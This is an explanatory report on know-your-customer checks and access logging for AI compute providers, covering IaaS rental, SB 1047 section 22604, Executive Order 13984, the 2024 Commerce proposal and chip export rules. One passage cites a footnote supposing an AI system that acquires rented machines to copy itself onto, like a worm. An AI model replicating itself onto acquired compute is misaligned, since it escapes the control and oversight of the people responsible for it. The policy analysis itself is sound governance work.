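# Know-your-customer checks and access logging for AI compute providers

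## Renting AI compute and the records it leaves

Governments have tried to require companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) to carry out know-your-customer checks and log access. The companies would have to establish who is renting their machines and keep a record of the date, time and network address each time a customer connects to those machines or changes them. In AI policy, the customers of interest are the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which take enormous amounts of computing power to train.

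*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls a firm that makes this computing available a compute provider. Most compute providers sell Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS). Under the standard US definition, published by the national standards agency in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), an IaaS customer rents processing, storage and networks and can run any software on them, including its own operating system. The provider controls the underlying hardware. Someone who reads email in a browser is instead using Software as a Service, in which the seller runs a finished application. An IaaS provider therefore knows a good deal about the machines it rents out but rather little about the programs running on them.

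Developers rent compute because data centers are expensive to build and cheaper to run at large scale, which is also why the business is concentrated. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure, then worth roughly $180 billion.

### From opening an account to copying out the model

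Renting a training cluster, a group of linked machines that work on one job, starts much like opening any business account. At CoreWeave, which specializes in machines for AI, staff approve the customer's organization and email an invitation. The first person invited becomes the account's administrator by default. Administrators can invite colleagues and decide who can create clusters or see the bills. Users also create access tokens, secret strings that programs use instead of a password.

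A competitor, Lambda, rents out clusters of 16 to 512 AI chips through a web form, and Lambda's *1-Click Clusters* describes the process. The customer logs in and supplies an SSH key, a cryptographic key that lets its holder log in to a remote machine. The customer then chooses a cluster type, a region and a number of weeks, confirms the billing details and submits a request. If Lambda approves, it sends an invoice, which the customer must pay within ten days or risk losing the reservation. The cluster starts automatically on the agreed day. Lambda lists Nvidia's B200 chips at $8.87 an hour each for clusters of 256 or more, so two weeks with 512 of them would cost about $1.5 million before tax.

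Heim and colleagues estimate that training a frontier model in 2024 took tens of thousands of chips. Customers on this scale often fix the total amount of computing in a contract before they start, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Some customers rent virtual machines, which are slices of a physical computer that the provider's software keeps separate. Others rent whole computers, known as bare metal, and supply all the software themselves, but the provider still controls the network around the machines.

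Once the cluster is running, the developer's engineers log in to it over the internet. Three machines in each Lambda cluster have public addresses, and the engineers reach the rest through them. The engineers copy in their code and training data and submit the job to a scheduler, a program that divides work among the machines. Training a large model can take weeks or months.

Training produces a set of files holding the model weights. The weights are the numbers adjusted during training, often many billions of them, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes them as the cluster's primary output when training finishes. Anyone who has the files and enough suitable hardware can run the model, regardless of who owned the machines that trained it. A developer renting from Lambda has reason to copy the files promptly,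 because Lambda permanently deletes everything on the machines' local disks when a reservation ends.

### Provider, developer and user

The compute provider's customer is the developer. The people who later use the finished model are usually the developer's customers, and the compute provider has no account for them. For example, if someone asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, the request is made under an account with the chatbot company. If that company rents its machines, the compute provider's records list only the chatbot company as the customer.

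The company that serves a model to users may not be the one that trained it, so *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats the deployer and the developer as separate roles. A deployer that rents machines is also a compute customer, but checking its identity is different from checking its users' identities. Training customers, Ansari notes, are typically large, identifiable organizations with long-running jobs, whereas requests to a finished model are small, numerous, and often sent by other programs.

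Some companies are both compute provider and AI developer. Meta mostly uses its computing power itself, while Google both rents out machines and trains models on them. Heim and colleagues argue that such a company should not escape the rules by labeling its own use "internal". They admit that supervision is harder here, since provider and developer have the same interests and could collude, and they suggest direct inspections or whistleblower protection as possible remedies. Resellers, by contrast, add a middleman, because they rent machines from a provider and rent them out to others.

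### IP addresses and administrative actions

An IP address is the number a network uses to deliver data to the right place. Every connection to a provider includes one so that the provider can reply. The address identifies the connection, but by itself it doesn't identify the person using it. A whole office may share one address, a phone gets a new one when it moves from home Wi-Fi to a mobile network, and a virtual private network (VPN) replaces the customer's address with its own. The address is more useful when the provider can pair it with an account. An access record does this by listing which account connected or gave a command, from which IP address, and when.

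An administrative action is a command that changes the rented infrastructure or somebody's rights over it. Customers give these commands through the control plane, the provider's own interface for managing what they have rented. AWS's *Logging management events* offers plenty of examples, of which five give the flavor:

- starting machines
- shutting machines down
- attaching a set of permissions to a role that users or programs can take on
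- creating a subnet, which is a section of a private network
- setting up a log of the account's activity

AWS also records logins to its web console and commands that only look something up, such as a request for a list of running machines. These records can help establish who accessed an account.

Much of what a developer does bypasses the control plane. An engineer who has logged in to a rented machine types commands directly to its operating system, without using the provider's interface. For example, to let another person into a Lambda cluster, the company's instructions have the customer run a command that writes the newcomer's key into a file on each machine, so the change in access happens inside the cluster. Copying files out of storage also bypasses the control plane. According to AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?*, reading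 a stored file is a "data event", which the logs that customers set up leave out by default. A developer, or a thief, could therefore copy the weights from AWS storage without that step appearing in a default log.

### Knowing the customer and recording what its accounts do

Know-your-customer (KYC) is a term from banking. US law requires banks to have a customer identification program, a written procedure for collecting, verifying and storing customers' identifying information. When a company opens an account, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Banks must examine riskier customers more closely, monitor accounts after they open, and report suspicious activity to the government. These rules are meant to stop criminals and terrorists from moving money using a false name or a shell company.

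Egan and Heim's history of bank reporting suggests that a rule alone may not achieve much. For more than a decade, US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports from banks rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid being reported.

If the same idea were applied to computing, a provider would ask a company for proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and what it wants the machines for. Egan and Heim think most of this would be easy to get, since any company with a bank account has already had to provide it. The exception is purpose, which a customer can state but the provider may have trouble confirming.

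California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to keep the IP addresses from which a customer reached or managed its rented machines, and to record when "each access or administrative action" took place (Section 22604; AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The duty would have applied when a customer used enough computing to train one of the frontier models that the bill covered.

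That requirement covers logging. A separate paragraph of the same section covers identity: who the prospective customer is, how it pays, the email address and telephone number the operator used to verify it, and its business purpose. A California Assembly committee called all of the operators' duties "know your customer", and people often use the term that loosely. But an investigator needs both kinds of record. An access record shows which of a company's accounts started a thousand machines one night, which the company's verified name alone does not. If nobody checked the customer's identity, though, the access record may lead only to an invented name and a prepaid card. A mismatch between the two records can also be useful. If an intruder steals an engineer's token, the identity file still points to the developer, while the IP address may be one that none of the developer's staff has ever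 used.

### What the provider does not see

Providers keep many records that no law requires, because they need them to send bills, catch fraud and repair faults. Heim and colleagues interviewed commercial providers and read their privacy policies to find out what they collect. They classify IP addresses and access times as customer information, along with names and card numbers, but the table separates the two groups because SB 1047 did.

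| Kind of information | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity data | Name, billing address, payment details, contact details | Yes, though customers can falsify much of it |
| Access records | Account, IP address, date and time | Yes, though customers can disguise the address |
| Usage data | Number and type of chips, hours of use, power draw | Yes, and the billing figures are very hard to falsify |
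| Content | Code, training data, prompts, model outputs | Typically not |

Usage data lies outside the duty in SB 1047's logging sentence, but it does show what a customer could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual formula:

computing used = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds of activity × number of chips

A customer that runs 30,000 chips for 100 days, each at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, performs about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. This is just above the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047's definition of a covered model. A provider can therefore work out from its own bills that a customer had enough compute to train such a model, but it can't tell from the total whether the customer did, because the same chips could have been used to train several smaller models or answer users' questions.

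Providers' records do not include the data on which a developer trained its model, the prompts that users later typed or the answers they got. When a developer serves its model from rented machines, prompts and answers pass through the provider's hardware, but inside software that the developer controls. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically cannot keep or inspect this material, and that they deliberately design their services that way. Some also sell "confidential computing", which is meant to make it technically impossible for the provider to look at a customer's data. Egan and Heim regard this gap in the records as a merit of their proposal, since customer checks can work without anyone opening a developer's code or data. But the gap makes later investigations harder, because an entry showing that an account started 4,000 machines at 2:05 one morning would be the same whether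 the machines trained a language model or simulated the weather.

Each provider's records also cover only the compute it supplies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main limitation of provider data, which leaves out machines that developers own and which nobody adds up across providers. If a developer splits its work between two providers, each has records of only part of it, and neither has a routine way to learn about the other.

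## Why keep records on customers of AI compute

Two groups have asked for these records, for different reasons. AI policy researchers want governments to know who is training frontier models and to be able to stop some of them, so they mostly need records of who the customer is and how much computing it uses. US officials who investigate hacking want evidence that is still available after an attacker's rented server is gone, so IP addresses and access times are more useful to them.

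### Training that is hard to hide and easy to interrupt

By Egan and Heim's figures, the computing used to train leading AI models had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, and few developers could afford to build data centers to match. Later in 2023, in a comment to the US Commerce Department titled *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) calculated that a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy at least 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, with each chip working at 40 percent of its peak speed. At $5 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $350 million. They thought fewer than a dozen organizations trained on this scale, so a scheme aimed at them would have few customers to check.

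Computing power is also easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs. Heim and colleagues point out that outsiders can detect a large cluster, keep people from using it, and measure how much computing it does. All of this is hard to do with an algorithm, because anyone who has a copy can make more.

Rented chips are easier to control than exported ones. Once a chip has left the country, the US government has little control over who gets it or how they use it. Egan and Heim don't think a handful of chips matters much, but a buyer can combine many small shipments into one powerful cluster. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, and the provider can limit a customer's use or end it in the middle of a training run.

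When Egan and Heim wrote, US law made little use of this advantage. The government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned this. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected it to lose American providers business and push China toward supplying itself. They preferred that providers check every customer above a computing threshold and refuse large amounts of computing only to organizations on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American technology.

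In a footnote, they also consider a customer that is itself an AI system and acquires machines to copy itself onto, like a computer worm. Verifying that each large customer is a legitimate legal entity would make this harder.

Little of this argument depends on access logs. Egan and Heim's proposal lists IP addresses from a "country of concern" as one sign of risk among many. Most of the other signs concern who owns and runs the customer, where its money comes from, and how much computing it wants. A government that accepted the whole argument could therefore ask providers for customers' identities and billing totals without asking for access logs.

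### Record keeping among a provider's four roles

Heim and colleagues developed the idea into a broader account of what providers could do for regulators. One of their comparisons is with airlines, which maintain security plans, keep records on passengers, check that passengers are who they claim to be, and turn some away at the gate. A compute provider would have four similar roles:

- as a securer, it protects the models on its machines from theft
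- as a record keeper, it stores high-level information about customers and their usage
- as a verifier, it checks who customers are and whether their account of their work is true
- as an enforcer, it cuts off customers who break the rules

Record keeping is the least demanding role for a provider, which only has to collect and store information that it mostly has already. Verification takes more effort. For example, if a developer with enough compute to train a frontier model says that it trained several small ones instead, the provider must find out whether that is true. KYC involves both roles, since the provider records a customer's name and then verifies it.

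Heim and colleagues judge both record keeping and cutting off an account "highly feasible". They call identity checks "likely feasible" if the process is rigorous enough. When they wrote, providers could not shut down one particular model, because they would have had to look at the customer's code or data.

Heim and colleagues give three ways governments could use records on compute customers: to follow the general direction of AI development, to link accounts to real people and companies, and to work out after an incident what went wrong and who was responsible. They want the law to require these records partly because a developer that is breaking the law may not keep good ones of its own. They treat reporting to the government as a separate matter. In many cases a provider could keep its records to itself until it received a warrant, although regulators might want automatic reports of very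 large training runs.

### Evidence that outlasts a rented server

The US government first became interested in these records because of foreign hackers. In January 2021, the White House issued Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose customer checks for American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers. According to the order, foreign hackers rent American servers for their attacks, then move to new ones and destroy the evidence before officials can obtain it through legal process, and foreign resellers help them avoid detection.

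*Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that American servers are attractive because traffic from them looks domestic. The SolarWinds espionage campaign came to light the month before the order. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said the hackers "exclusively used US cloud infrastructure" to make themselves harder for US intelligence to track, according to Route Fifty's *Trump's last-day order clamps down on foreign access to US-based IaaS* (2021).

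A court can order a provider to hand over only records that exist. If a hacker opens an account on Monday, attacks on Tuesday and closes the account on Wednesday, and the victim notices three months later, the provider has already wiped the machines and rented them to someone else. Investigators have only what the provider recorded about the account, such as who opened it, how they paid, and which IP addresses they connected from and when. If the same card or address turns up on another account, investigators may find more of the hacker's servers, and perhaps other victims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* describes hackers who quickly set up, use and abandon accounts to leave investigators little evidence, with layers of resellers between them and the provider.

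The government added AI to its argument three years later. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule to carry out the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security expressed concern that foreign hackers could rent enough computing power to train large models that would assist or automate their attacks.

The comparison between hacking and training is imperfect, because a hacker can replace a cheap server in minutes, while a developer using 48,000 chips can't find another 48,000 the next day. Heim and Egan noted that in 2023 a customer usually had to negotiate with the provider to get more than 512. Officials therefore have more time to ask questions while training is under way than they do in a hacking case. The case for keeping records is stronger once training has finished. The developer can copy out the weights and close the account, and any harm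 may appear long afterward, when only stored records remain. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training one, so someone who misuses a model on rented machines can switch machines much as a hacker does.

### What each use of the records requires

People who favor these records have four uses in mind, and some of them hardly involve access logs.

| Use | Identity data | IP addresses and administrative logs |
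|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Needed, along with usage totals | Occasionally helpful |
| Enforcing access limits | Needed | Helpful for noticing that an account has changed hands |
| Investigating a harm | Needed | Needed |
| Deterrence | Needed | Needed if the customer is to fear an investigation |

To give early warning, providers would watch for customers whose use is unusually large or growing fast. Heim and Egan suggest alerts when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. They also want the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on how much computing each region has contracted for, including amounts below the threshold. A jump in small contracts from China, for example, could mean that developers were splitting up large projects to avoid attention, or sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. Contracts and bills would show such a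 jump without IP addresses. IP addresses are more useful when a company's paperwork looks American but its engineers always connect from another country.

To enforce access limits, a provider needs customers' verified names so it can check them against a list of people it may not serve. It also needs logs, because the person who passed the check may not be the person using the account a year later. This is the stated purpose of the logging clause in Executive Order 13984, which calls for IP addresses and access times "related to ongoing verification" of who owns the account.

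Investigation is the use that needs both know-your-customer (KYC) records and access logs. *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a draft report by NSTAC, an advisory committee to the US president, found that tracing an attack to its source is more feasible after the attack than before it, though often slow and expensive. But industry representatives told the committee that nobody had shown that KYC information helps with such investigations.

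Deterrence depends on the other uses, because a customer who expects the provider to refuse service, or investigators to trace a harm, has a reason to go elsewhere. Whether that helps depends on who is trying to stop the customer. Alperovitch hoped that customer checks would push hackers offshore, where US agencies could track them more easily. Several people who briefed NSTAC worried about the same move, since foreign providers might refuse to cooperate. The committee observed that the effect would differ between agencies that rely on American courts and agencies that collect intelligence abroad. The move offshore looks worse for AI training, because a developer that leaves for an unregulated foreign provider is beyond the reach of the off switch that Egan and Heim value so much.

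### Adversaries who get past the checks

Critics doubt that dangerous customers will give their real names. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, raised this objection in its 2024 *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*. ITIF expects bad actors to use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies, or buy accounts other people have verified. Its example of a capable adversary is Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts and kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. The Institute for Security and Technology confirms that a "robust criminal market" exists for stolen cloud logins, often for accounts their owners no longer use.

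NSTAC similarly found that checks on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse, because the state-backed hackers who worry investigators most are also the best at passing for Americans. They can use American phone numbers and postal addresses, and connect through VPNs or hacked American computers. Using a hacked computer also makes the access logs less useful, since the provider records an innocent person's IP address. A rule that applies only to foreigners gives hackers another reason to pretend to be American, and ITIF adds that a provider can't tell who is foreign unless it checks everybody.

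NSTAC's finding warrants some caution because the White House had asked for advice on voluntary, industry-led ways to fight abuse. The committee also had little evidence either way. One government official told it that there were no data on whether a KYC rule would be useful.

Government agencies have since recommended KYC in a related field. In CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), nine agencies from six countries gave advice on "bulletproof" hosts, companies that knowingly rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. Many of these hosts resell machines leased from legitimate providers. The agencies advised internet service providers to collect and vet proof of identity, bank details and company information from new customers. They also suggested making customers send a code to the provider, because bulletproof hosts often use phone numbers and email addresses that can only receive messages.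 The agencies expected this to "raise the barrier" to criminals, but they reported no test of how well it works.

The objection is somewhat weaker for frontier training. A stolen login to a forgotten account might be enough to launch a cyberattack, but it won't get anyone tens of thousands of linked chips. Getting those takes money, planning and usually talks with the provider's sales staff. A well-funded shell company is the more realistic danger. Egan and Heim suggest that providers ask for beneficial owners and that government investigators carry out spot checks, which seem practical when there are so few large customers.

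A developer might also use its real name and stay just below the threshold at each of several providers. Bank customers split their transactions in a similar way after banks had to report those above $10,000, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim propose that providers compare their customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names two lists share. Competition law might prevent this, so they ask the government for guidance. Splitting the work also has a technical drawback, because developers prefer one cluster with fast connections between the chips to several scattered ones.

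### Developers who own their clusters

When a developer trains on its own machines, no outside provider has records on it. Heim and colleagues recognized this problem in 2024, noting that the most advanced AI research was taking place at the largest data center companies or in partnership with them. OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic worked with Amazon and Google, so outside companies kept records on both developers. Meta and Google, however, could train on their own machines.

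This gap matters little for identity checks, since a company with a data center full of AI chips is rarely anonymous. It matters more for investigations, because the only access logs belong to the company under investigation, which could delete them or never have kept them. An outside provider has less to hide. The gap also weakens access limits, because nobody outside the company can switch the machines off.

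Egan and Heim wanted the option of extending their scheme to in-house computing, with large technology companies monitoring themselves and keeping the same records as a provider. They thought this would probably require new legal authority, since the 2021 order covered only rented infrastructure. A government can also get information directly from developers. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports from companies developing the most powerful models, wherever they trained them.

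Another approach is to track the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of chips and identity checks on the people who buy them. This would show who owned a large cluster, but not who logged in to it at a given time.

The checks could also widen the gap. If only renters face scrutiny, a rich developer has one more reason to build its own data center. Heim and Egan argue that the United States benefits when developers rent, and they want controls that disrupt the rental business as little as possible. In 2023 the high cost of building a data center favored renting, though that cost matters least to the biggest developers.

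### Compute as a proxy for danger

Any scheme that applies only above a computing threshold rests on the assumption that more computing means more danger, which was never exactly true. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some small, specialized models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and they leave those models to other safeguards. A customer's total computing use is also only a rough guide to the size of any one model, because developers experiment along the way. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the training run itself. Their proposal leaves out the computing a model uses to answer questions after training.

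The assumption weakens further as developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less computing. If the computing needed halved every year, for example, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth of that in three years, well below the old threshold. At Heim and Egan's prices, its cost would fall from $350 million to about $44 million.

Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that progress of this kind would soon make any fixed threshold out of date, but they still defend thresholds because regulators can measure computing before a model exists. The main alternative is to test finished models for dangerous abilities, and such tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. The researchers would have experts revise the threshold regularly. The experts could lower it whenever a new model matched an older one's test scores with less computing.

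Some writers want a threshold above which governments can stop training, so a badly chosen threshold would be harmful. A KYC scheme can tolerate more error, since a harmless company above the threshold mainly has to fill in some forms. ITIF complains that KYC rules treat large customers as suspects. That is a fair criticism of automatic reports to the government, but it applies less to records that stay with the provider.

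Lowering the threshold weakens the claim that KYC would be cheap. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that banks and other financial firms in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, and they reply that a threshold of 10^26 operations would affect very few customers. If the threshold has to fall eightfold to cover models with the same abilities, the rules will apply to more customers, and the added ones will be smaller companies that can less easily afford to comply. A fixed threshold would still cover the newest models as long as those keep growing, but it would miss cheaper models that match the dangerous ones of a few years earlier.

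Egan and Heim suggest a two-level compromise, in which providers lightly check all their IaaS customers and thoroughly investigate only those above the threshold. If a small model caused harm, investigators would then have at least a name to start from. But providers would have to collect information on many people who will never train a frontier model.

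## What laws and bills have required

Since 2021, a US executive order, a regulation that the Commerce Department proposed under it, and California's SB 1047 have each included a draft requirement for compute providers to record IP addresses and administrative actions. No provider has had to comply with any of these drafts. India imposed a comparable requirement on cloud companies in 2022, and the United States introduced customer checks through its export controls on AI chips in November 2026.

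The table leaves out the 2021 order, which gave instructions only to the government, and compares four texts written to bind companies.

| | US proposal, January 2024 | SB 1047, section 22604 | US export rule, section 744.24 | India's cybersecurity directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check customers or keep records | US IaaS providers, and their foreign resellers | Operators of large computing clusters | Chip exporters and data centers abroad | Data centers, cloud, virtual-server and VPN companies |
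| On whom | Foreign customers | Customers using enough compute to train a covered model | Customers with possible ties to China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries | All customers |
| IP addresses and access times | Yes | Yes, for each access or administrative action | Not mentioned in the rule's official summary | Addresses the customer uses, plus the address and time of sign-up |
| For how long | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Seven years, but perhaps not for the access logs | Five years, the general term for export records | Five years after the customer leaves |
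| Who may see them | Commerce could review the provider's program | State attorney general, on request | Export-control officials | The national cybersecurity agency, on demand |
| Penalty | Fines, and prison for willful violations | Up to $50,000 for a first violation | Fines, and prison for willful violations | Up to a year in prison, a fine, or both |
| Status in December 2026 | Not in force | Vetoed | In force since November 19, 2026 | In force since 2022 |

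### Executive Order 13984

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, his last full day of that term. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose regulations, under which American IaaS providers would verify the identity of every foreign person who opened an account. They would also have to keep:

- the customer's name, national identification number and address
- the means and source of payment, including card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets
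- the email address and telephone number used to verify the customer
- the IP addresses used for access or administration, with the date and time of each access or action

The order limited the last item to records "related to ongoing verification" of who owned or controlled the account. A provider could read this as covering every record, since any login is some evidence of who controls an account. It could also read it as covering only the records it uses to check identity, such as a first login from a new country, and discard records of thousands of routine commands. Investigators would lose important evidence under the narrower reading, because one of those commands may have started the machine used in an attack.

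The second part of the order covered "special measures". If many people in a foreign country were using American infrastructure for hacking, or if a particular foreign person had a pattern of doing so, Commerce could restrict or prohibit their accounts. Commerce could also exempt providers from the identity checks if they followed good security practices.

Commerce missed the deadline. In September 2021 it published a preliminary notice asking for advice, which drew 21 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that also runs export controls, later summarized them. Many commenters supported record-keeping duties across a wide range of products. Providers did not collect a standard set of customer data, but they normally required an email address and a payment method. Most commenters wanted the department to weigh the costs, which they expected to be substantial,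 and some thought hackers would get around the checks. Some commenters wanted the broadest possible definition of a provider, while others wanted to exclude companies that sell finished applications or software platforms.

### The 2024 proposal and the end of the AI order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, restarted the work. It directed the Commerce Department to make American providers report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could help with hacking. Each report would at least identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers verify their own customers and pass on the same reports about training. A provider would have to stop supplying any reseller that refused.

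On January 29, 2024, three years after the first order, BIS published a proposed rule to carry out both. Every American IaaS provider, including American resellers, would need a written customer identification program. The required information again included the IP addresses a customer used to access or administer the account. Providers would have to keep this information for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. They would also have to certify their programs to Commerce each year.

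Under the proposal, a provider could avoid the identification program by showing that it already followed best practices for deterring abuse. Some commenters had opposed any exemption as contrary to the purpose of the 2021 order. Their objection is especially strong for logging, because the biggest cloud companies have the largest security teams and would probably find an exemption easiest to get, and they also rent out much of the compute that frontier developers use. An exempt provider might still keep excellent logs for its own purposes, but this rule would no longer require it to. The exemption covered the identification program that the 2021 order required, not the duty to report AI training, which came from a separate order.

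The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. Civil penalties under that law can reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. California later set far lower penalties for failing to keep nearly the same record.

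Comments on the proposed rule closed on April 29, 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule by January 20, 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training and the detailed requirements for foreign resellers. Executive Order 13984, which is about hackers and does not mention AI models, was left in place and is the surviving basis for logging compute customers.

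The 2024 proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. Executive Order 13984, issued in 2021, is still in force, but it directs Commerce to act and does not itself require providers to keep logs. If Commerce returned to the proposal, it could rely on that order for the identity checks and access records, but it would need other authority for the AI reports.

### How section 22604 changed the wording

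Much of section 22604 of SB 1047 comes from the 2021 order. The list of payment details, from "associated financial institution" to "wallet address identifier", is the same almost word for word. Unlike the order, the bill was not limited to foreign customers, did not require a national identification number, and did require the customer's business purpose. It also left out the condition that access records relate to ongoing verification, so a cluster operator would have had to keep the time of "each access or administrative action" whether or not the entry helped to confirm who controlled the account.

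Under the order, logs were for checking identity, so a provider satisfied that a command came from the verified customer could argue that it no longer needed the entry. The bill dropped that purpose and would have required the provider to keep the entry anyway, which would have made the log a general record of activity.

The bill covered fewer companies than the federal proposal. The text that AGORA reproduces defines a "computing cluster" as machines joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. The duties applied once a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, so they did not affect companies that rented out only ordinary web servers.

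That trigger could leave gaps in the logs, because a customer may run a cluster for weeks before its total use is enough to train a covered model. If the duty to log began only then, the operator could lawfully lack records of the first logins, the creation of user accounts and the arrival of the training data. The paragraph on identity refers to a "prospective customer", which suggests that the drafters expected operators to act before any computing took place, but the paragraph on logging says only "customer". A cautious operator would have logged the activity of every customer who had reserved enough machines to train a covered model.

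The bill was also less strict about new customers than repeat ones. An operator had to obtain a customer's identifying information and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. The bill expressly required the operator to validate that information only if the customer "repeatedly" used enough compute to train a covered model, and then before each use. A reference to contact details "used to verify" identity implies some initial checking, but the section does not specify how much. A shell company that rented a cluster only once to train a model would have faced the weaker requirement.

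### Seven years of what?

Paragraph (4) of section 22604(a) requires operators to "retain" IP addresses and access times but sets no retention period. The next paragraph sets a seven-year period, but for "appropriate records of actions taken under this section", including the operator's policies and procedures. The operator must give these records to the attorney general "upon request".

It is unclear whether the seven years apply to the access logs. One can argue that they do, because the operator retains IP addresses under the section and the log is the natural record of that action. It would also be odd to write a retention duty with no end date next to a paragraph that gives one.

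The words fit the opposite reading at least as well, that operators need not keep access logs for seven years. "Actions taken under this section" are the operator's actions, such as checking a name or assessing a customer's plans, while an access log mostly records the customer's actions. The paragraph's only example, policies and procedures, is also a compliance document. On this reading, an operator might keep a memo for seven years showing that it had a logging policy, but delete the logs much sooner. The word "appropriate" gives the operator further discretion.

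The same ambiguity affects who could see the logs. The attorney general's right to records "upon request" is in the paragraph with the seven-year requirement. If that paragraph does not cover access logs, the state would have needed a subpoena or other legal process to get them. Adding the phrase "including the records described in paragraph (4)" would have settled both questions, which no court will now decide.

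### Corporate details, shutdown and fines

To protect privacy, subdivision (c) allowed operators to set reasonable requirements for customers so that operators would not have to collect personal information they did not already collect. The bill gave the example of requiring companies to submit corporate contact details instead of a named individual's.

An operator might have used the same subdivision to make a corporate customer route all its staff through one company gateway. Every login would then come from the company's IP address, and the operator would have no record of anyone's home connection. This would protect employees but make the log less useful. If somebody at the company started a thousand machines at 3 a.m., the operator could trace that to the company, but only the company's internal records might show who did it. The subdivision was permissive, so an operator could also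 have kept collecting personal details as before.

In addition to paperwork, the section required the operator to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models.

For a breach of the section, the attorney general could seek up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. A covered model by definition cost more than $100 million in computing to train, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been less than 0.05 percent of that cost. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order, and an order to start keeping records would probably have worried a large cloud company more than the fine.

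### The veto and the state laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in risky settings. Both objections concerned the rules for models. Newsom raised no separate objection to logging or customer checks, so the veto is poor evidence that California rejected them on their merits.

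California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the section on private clusters. New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers. Neither law imposes duties on a company merely for renting machines to a developer. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds independent audits of large frontier developers but also appears to leave out compute providers.

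So the states now get their information from the developer. A developer's incident report may explain what a model did in far more detail than a list of IP addresses. But if the developer is hiding something, or nobody knows who it is, the state laws don't give investigators a second set of records from a compute provider.

### Export controls before they covered renting

Federal export law offered another way to require customer checks, because companies need a license from BIS to send advanced AI chips to certain countries, and BIS can attach conditions to the license. For years, though, this power did not cover renting out computing capacity through the cloud. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that such services were not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

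The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version in January 2026. This bill would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology, much as it controls shipments. The bill does not specify which customer records providers must keep, so any duty to log would have to come from later BIS regulations.

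### Customer screening in the January 2026 chip rule

In the same month, BIS relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China and made customer screening a condition. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse a license to ship them to China or Macau. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter provides a set of certifications. Several concern supply, including a cap on exports to China at half the volume shipped to American customers. Others concern who will use the chips remotely.

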